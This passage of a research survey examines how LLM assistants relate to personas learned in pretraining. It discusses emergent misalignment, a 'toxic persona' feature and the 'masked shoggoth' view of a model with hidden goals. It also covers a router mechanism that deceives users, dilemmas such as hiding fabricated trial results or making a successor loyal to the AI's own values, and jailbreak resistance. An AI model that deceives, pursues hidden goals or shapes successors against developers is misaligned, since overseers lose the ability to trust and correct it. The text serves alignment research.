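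Critics have objected that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code mean no harm, so if the trained models had stayed harmless, a supporter could have said that the Assistant had only become careless. The calculation partly addresses this objection, because many examples can outweigh a low starting probability. But the 30% and 90% figures are invented, and a character who always writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless would fit the examples at least as well as a malicious one. The persona selection model is therefore consistent with emergent misalignment but does not clearly imply it.

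In a related result that is harder to explain in either direction, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Few present-day writers use those names, so the examples do point to a speaker from that time.

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for patterns of activity that became stronger in its emergently misaligned versions. One of them, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening the feature increased the misconduct, and weakening it reduced the misconduct. Because they changed the feature directly, the result is good evidence that the extra training drew on something the model had already learned about characters.

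These results favour the view that the model imitates a population of human authors over the view that it copies one, since a copy of one person would have no other characters to turn into. They do not show that the model switches between complete people. As with the persona vectors found early in pretraining, the feature may represent one trait that many speakers share.

### Agency beyond the persona

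Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI assistant does, and leave the question open. They focus on agency, by which they roughly mean having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them.

- On the "masked shoggoth" view, the model is itself an agent with alien goals, pictured as a tentacled creature. It plays the Assistant only as long as that serves those goals, and could one day drop the mask.
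- On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral engine that runs a simulation. Any goals belong to the characters in it.
- On the "router" view, the model always speaks as some persona, but post-training has given it a simple mechanism for choosing which one, and that mechanism can serve an end that no persona has.

The paper illustrates the router with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice normally and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened, but the system as a whole still deceives the user. Studying the honesty of each character would not reveal the deception.

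Outside conversations, assistants mostly behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without a conversation format, it continued them as part of a computer file. This counts against a strong shoggoth view, because an agent with its own goals would presumably pursue them in other kinds of text too.

A second test gave a different result. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign a task based on the result. Heads meant a probability question about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the outcome of the flip. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails about the same probability, since the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The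 preference for the liked task held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which one was assigned to heads. The model's base version usually stayed near 50%.

The base model's result is what we would expect under the process reading if the predictor has no character of its own. The finished model's result shows that post-training can change this, even in text supposedly written by someone other than the Assistant. It does not settle where the preference resides. The model may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, the Assistant's traits may carry over to other speakers, or the model may now predict that stories will go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations favour any one view by much.

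Marks and colleagues expect personas to explain most behaviour because adapting an existing ability is simpler than learning a new one. Nearly all post-training examples are conversations in which the assistant acts as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. A network that can already simulate such people can fit these examples by adapting that ability, much as evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. But programs such as AlphaZero learned to pursue a goal without human examples, so reinforcement learning can create agency that doesn't come from a persona. Marks and colleagues expect the argument that post-training teaches little to weaken as developers do more post-training. It grew substantially during 2025, and they did not find the persona selection model a worse guide that year, though this is their impression, not something they measured.

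### Self-models and the default persona

Other researchers doubt that selection from a set of characters is the right description. They argue that an assistant forms a self-model, a working idea of what it is, which affects what it does. People also infer who they are from their past behaviour and then reflect on it, but we wouldn't normally describe a person as narrowing down a fixed list of possible personalities.

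Some people expect the self-image that assistants take over from humans to be unstable once assistants have room to reflect on it, because an AI system's situation differs from that of anyone in the corpus. For example, a user can return a conversation to an earlier point and try again. If the assistant has explained why it is suspicious, the user now knows what to avoid, while the assistant has no memory of the first attempt. A person who refuses a manipulative request never faces this, so the way people respond may be a poor one for an assistant to inherit. An assistant could also identify with one conversation, a character, a set of parameters or a whole family of models. Replacement by a newer model would resemble death if it identifies with its parameters, but growing older if it identifies with the family.

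Both accounts fit much of the present evidence, since a self-model built from human text will look like a human persona. Their predictions differ most for an assistant that reflects at length on its situation without new examples of how it should behave. If the assistant settles on a way of seeing itself that no one in the corpus had, that would favour the self-model account. But the persona selection model can explain some change of this kind, because text by and about earlier assistants enters later corpora and adds new characters to choose from.

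Whichever account is right, the Assistant has a special status among the model's personas. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 22 roles, from librarian to dragon, and had it summarise 30 news articles in one sentence each in every role. The model then read the summaries, either in one of the roles or as the Assistant, its ordinary self, and judged whether it had written them. As the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's. The more the model's internal activity in a role differed from its activity as the Assistant, the less likely it was to claim that role's text as its own.

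The more colourful roles followed a different rule. In the role of a pirate, the model identified a dragon's summaries as its own with probability 0.97, but in the role of a dragon it identified a pirate's as its own with a probability of only 0.30. The best predictor of such judgements was how much less uncertain the model was about the text in its current role than as the Assistant. When G. replaced the Assistant with other personas in this comparison, none worked as well overall. For seven of the eight most distinctive roles, the Assistant ranked among the top three of 23 candidates. G. suggests that a model playing a pirate in effect chooses between the pirate and the Assistant as the writer of the text.

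This evidence comes from one model and consists of correlations, without interventions. Post-training also does not reliably make a model better at judging authorship. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared post-trained models with their base versions on the same prompts and found that post-training made these judgements less sensitive on average, though not for every model or kind of text.

### Building a persona from the first token

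If the Assistant consists of characters from the corpus, developers could write the character they want into the corpus. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested this more directly than earlier work had. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant, and had another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, write short first-person comments on pretraining documents, applying these principles. They placed each comment, or reflection, at a random point in a document, and it drew only on the text before it. The same special marker introduced both the reflections and, later, the assistant's replies in conversations.

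The reflections averaged 53 tokens. They went into about 51 million documents, a tenth of the corpus, and added only 0.55% to its length. Half of the annotated text was everything a classifier rated harmful. The other half was a random sample of harmless documents, included so that the persona would not appear only beside harmful text.

The researchers trained one set of models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and another with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. Within each set, one model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only in the final stage. The second model had already trained on the same documents without reflections, and when the documents were repeated with reflections, its loss was computed only on the reflections. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens and differed only in the timing of the reflections. A third model received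 reflections on both schedules, a fourth received none, and a fifth trained without the harmful documents. The researchers then trained all the models on the same 300,000 sample conversations.

The early model chose the safe option more often on dilemmas in which an AI system can choose a risky action, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

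| Test | Compared with | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-risk dilemmas | Late reflections | about 4 | 19 |
| AI-risk dilemmas | No reflections | about 2 | 18 |
| Hard questions on the constitution | Late reflections | about 7 | 14 |

Going by the first two rows, the late model did no better on the dilemmas than the model without reflections, and perhaps slightly worse. Judged by their choices, the 3-billion-parameter models that started early put truthfulness and justice first, while the others put learning and creativity first.

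Timing mattered much less for resistance to jailbreaks. All the models trained on reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the two trained without them, and starting late worked as well as starting early or slightly better. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the habit of refusing, while a change in values has to start earlier.

The early model's lead on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. The same Qwen model wrote the answers in the sample conversations to express the same persona. When post-training used the original answers to the same prompts instead, the values from pretraining did not carry over to the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues call this link between the two stages persona binding. They also tested removing every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited the missing article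 at 21% of the usual rate, while the model without reflections never did, so the assistant can use content that appeared only in its pretraining data.

This is the closest thing to a controlled test of the persona selection model, and it supports the claim that post-training draws on personas learned in pretraining. It does not support the paper's stronger conclusion that post-training cannot install values absent from pretraining, because the model was only trained to imitate single replies, without the reinforcement learning that developers now use heavily.

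The growth from 4 to 19 points is also hard to interpret. The larger models had more parameters and were trained on five times as much text, so we can't tell which made the difference, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Even the larger models are tiny by current standards. They often hedged or refused when they wrote freely, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the given options. A preference measured this way may not predict what an assistant would do with real tools.

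Another difficulty is that a model that could already follow a constitution wrote both the reflections and the sample answers, so the early model may have absorbed that model's values as well as the constitution's. The early model's priorities did correlate strongly with those of leading assistants. However, third-person comments and plain summaries did little to raise constitution scores in tests at the smaller size, so something about a first-person speaker with stated values seems to matter, beyond exposure to another model's prose.

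Further training weakened the result but did not erase it. After 60,000 examples about chemistry, all the models made worse choices on the dilemmas, though the ones that started early still did better than the others. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both the models' choices on the dilemmas and their resistance to attacks.

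### What the corpus contains about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed what the corpus contained about AI systems in general instead of creating a particular speaker. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 550 billion tokens. One corpus was ordinary web text, and another left out most discussion of AI. To each of the other two, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles, stories and research papers, that made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents showed AI systems facing a high-stakes choice and behaving well in one corpus and badly in the other.

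In the test, the researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two options per question. In one question, the model had to design its successor and could make the new system loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The researchers had generated documents for the scenarios in the first group of questions below, but not for those in the second. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

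| Corpus | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The second column matters more because it shows that the model was not just reproducing correct answers to scenarios in its training data.

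The effect persisted after post-training on more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. But the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, contrary to the simple idea that bad stories about AI make bad assistants. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

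The process reading explains the main result best. The model has to learn from the documents that AI systems tend to act in a certain way, then apply this to a speaker introduced as an AI assistant. Copying the writers' style or opinions would not teach it what to choose, because the documents describe AI systems from outside.

The two studies found different effects of timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% for adding them throughout. Minder and colleagues found that adding reflections late did not improve results on the dilemmas. This may be because the documents in the first study are explicitly about AI systems facing such choices, which already links them to the assistant. The reflections comment on ordinary web pages, so the model has to generalize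 from them to what the same speaker would do in a very different situation. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying both the kind of document and the timing.

The study by Tice and colleagues has some of the same limits as the other study. Its models are small, its questions offer only two choices, and its post-training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The added documents lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment, since later narrow training still spoiled the better character the models started with.

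### How human the assistant remains

Human traits should be easiest to find in the base model, since post-training rewards things that people in the corpus often did not do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this with Psych-201, their collection of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Each record is a transcript of one participant's whole session, and they measured the log loss of models on that participant's responses.

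In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version did. The gap was small. Measured as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, it averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. In successive generations of the Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, while the base models got better at predicting people.

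The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. We would expect a large gap on reasoning because people rely on rules of thumb that lead to errors, while post-training rewards the correct answer. Post-trained models also tend to put most of their probability on one answer, which would raise their loss on varied human responses. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because it would leave the accuracy of their top choice unchanged, and the researchers found that their top choice became less accurate.

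Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further on part of the same kind of data. It predicted people's behaviour better than the model it was built from, even on new tasks ($d = 0.28$). The human behaviour an assistant keeps therefore depends on what developers train it to do.

Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and similar details, where available. This improved predictions of the participant's responses by close to zero for both base and post-trained models ($d$ between −0.02 and 0.02). The result is evidence against the idea that a short description is enough to make a model imitate a particular person. It is weaker evidence against the view that a model can pick out one character from a population, because the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses,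 which may reveal more about the next one than age or nationality does.

Post-training also changes how strongly a model reacts to such descriptions. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2026) varied one attribute of a described person at a time and compared base models with their trained versions. In OLMo-3, training on sample conversations strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three kinds of task. In comparisons with human surveys, the trained version always reacted more strongly than the base model, but it sometimes matched people's answers less well. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this loss of accuracy, but the model still put some groups of people in the wrong order.
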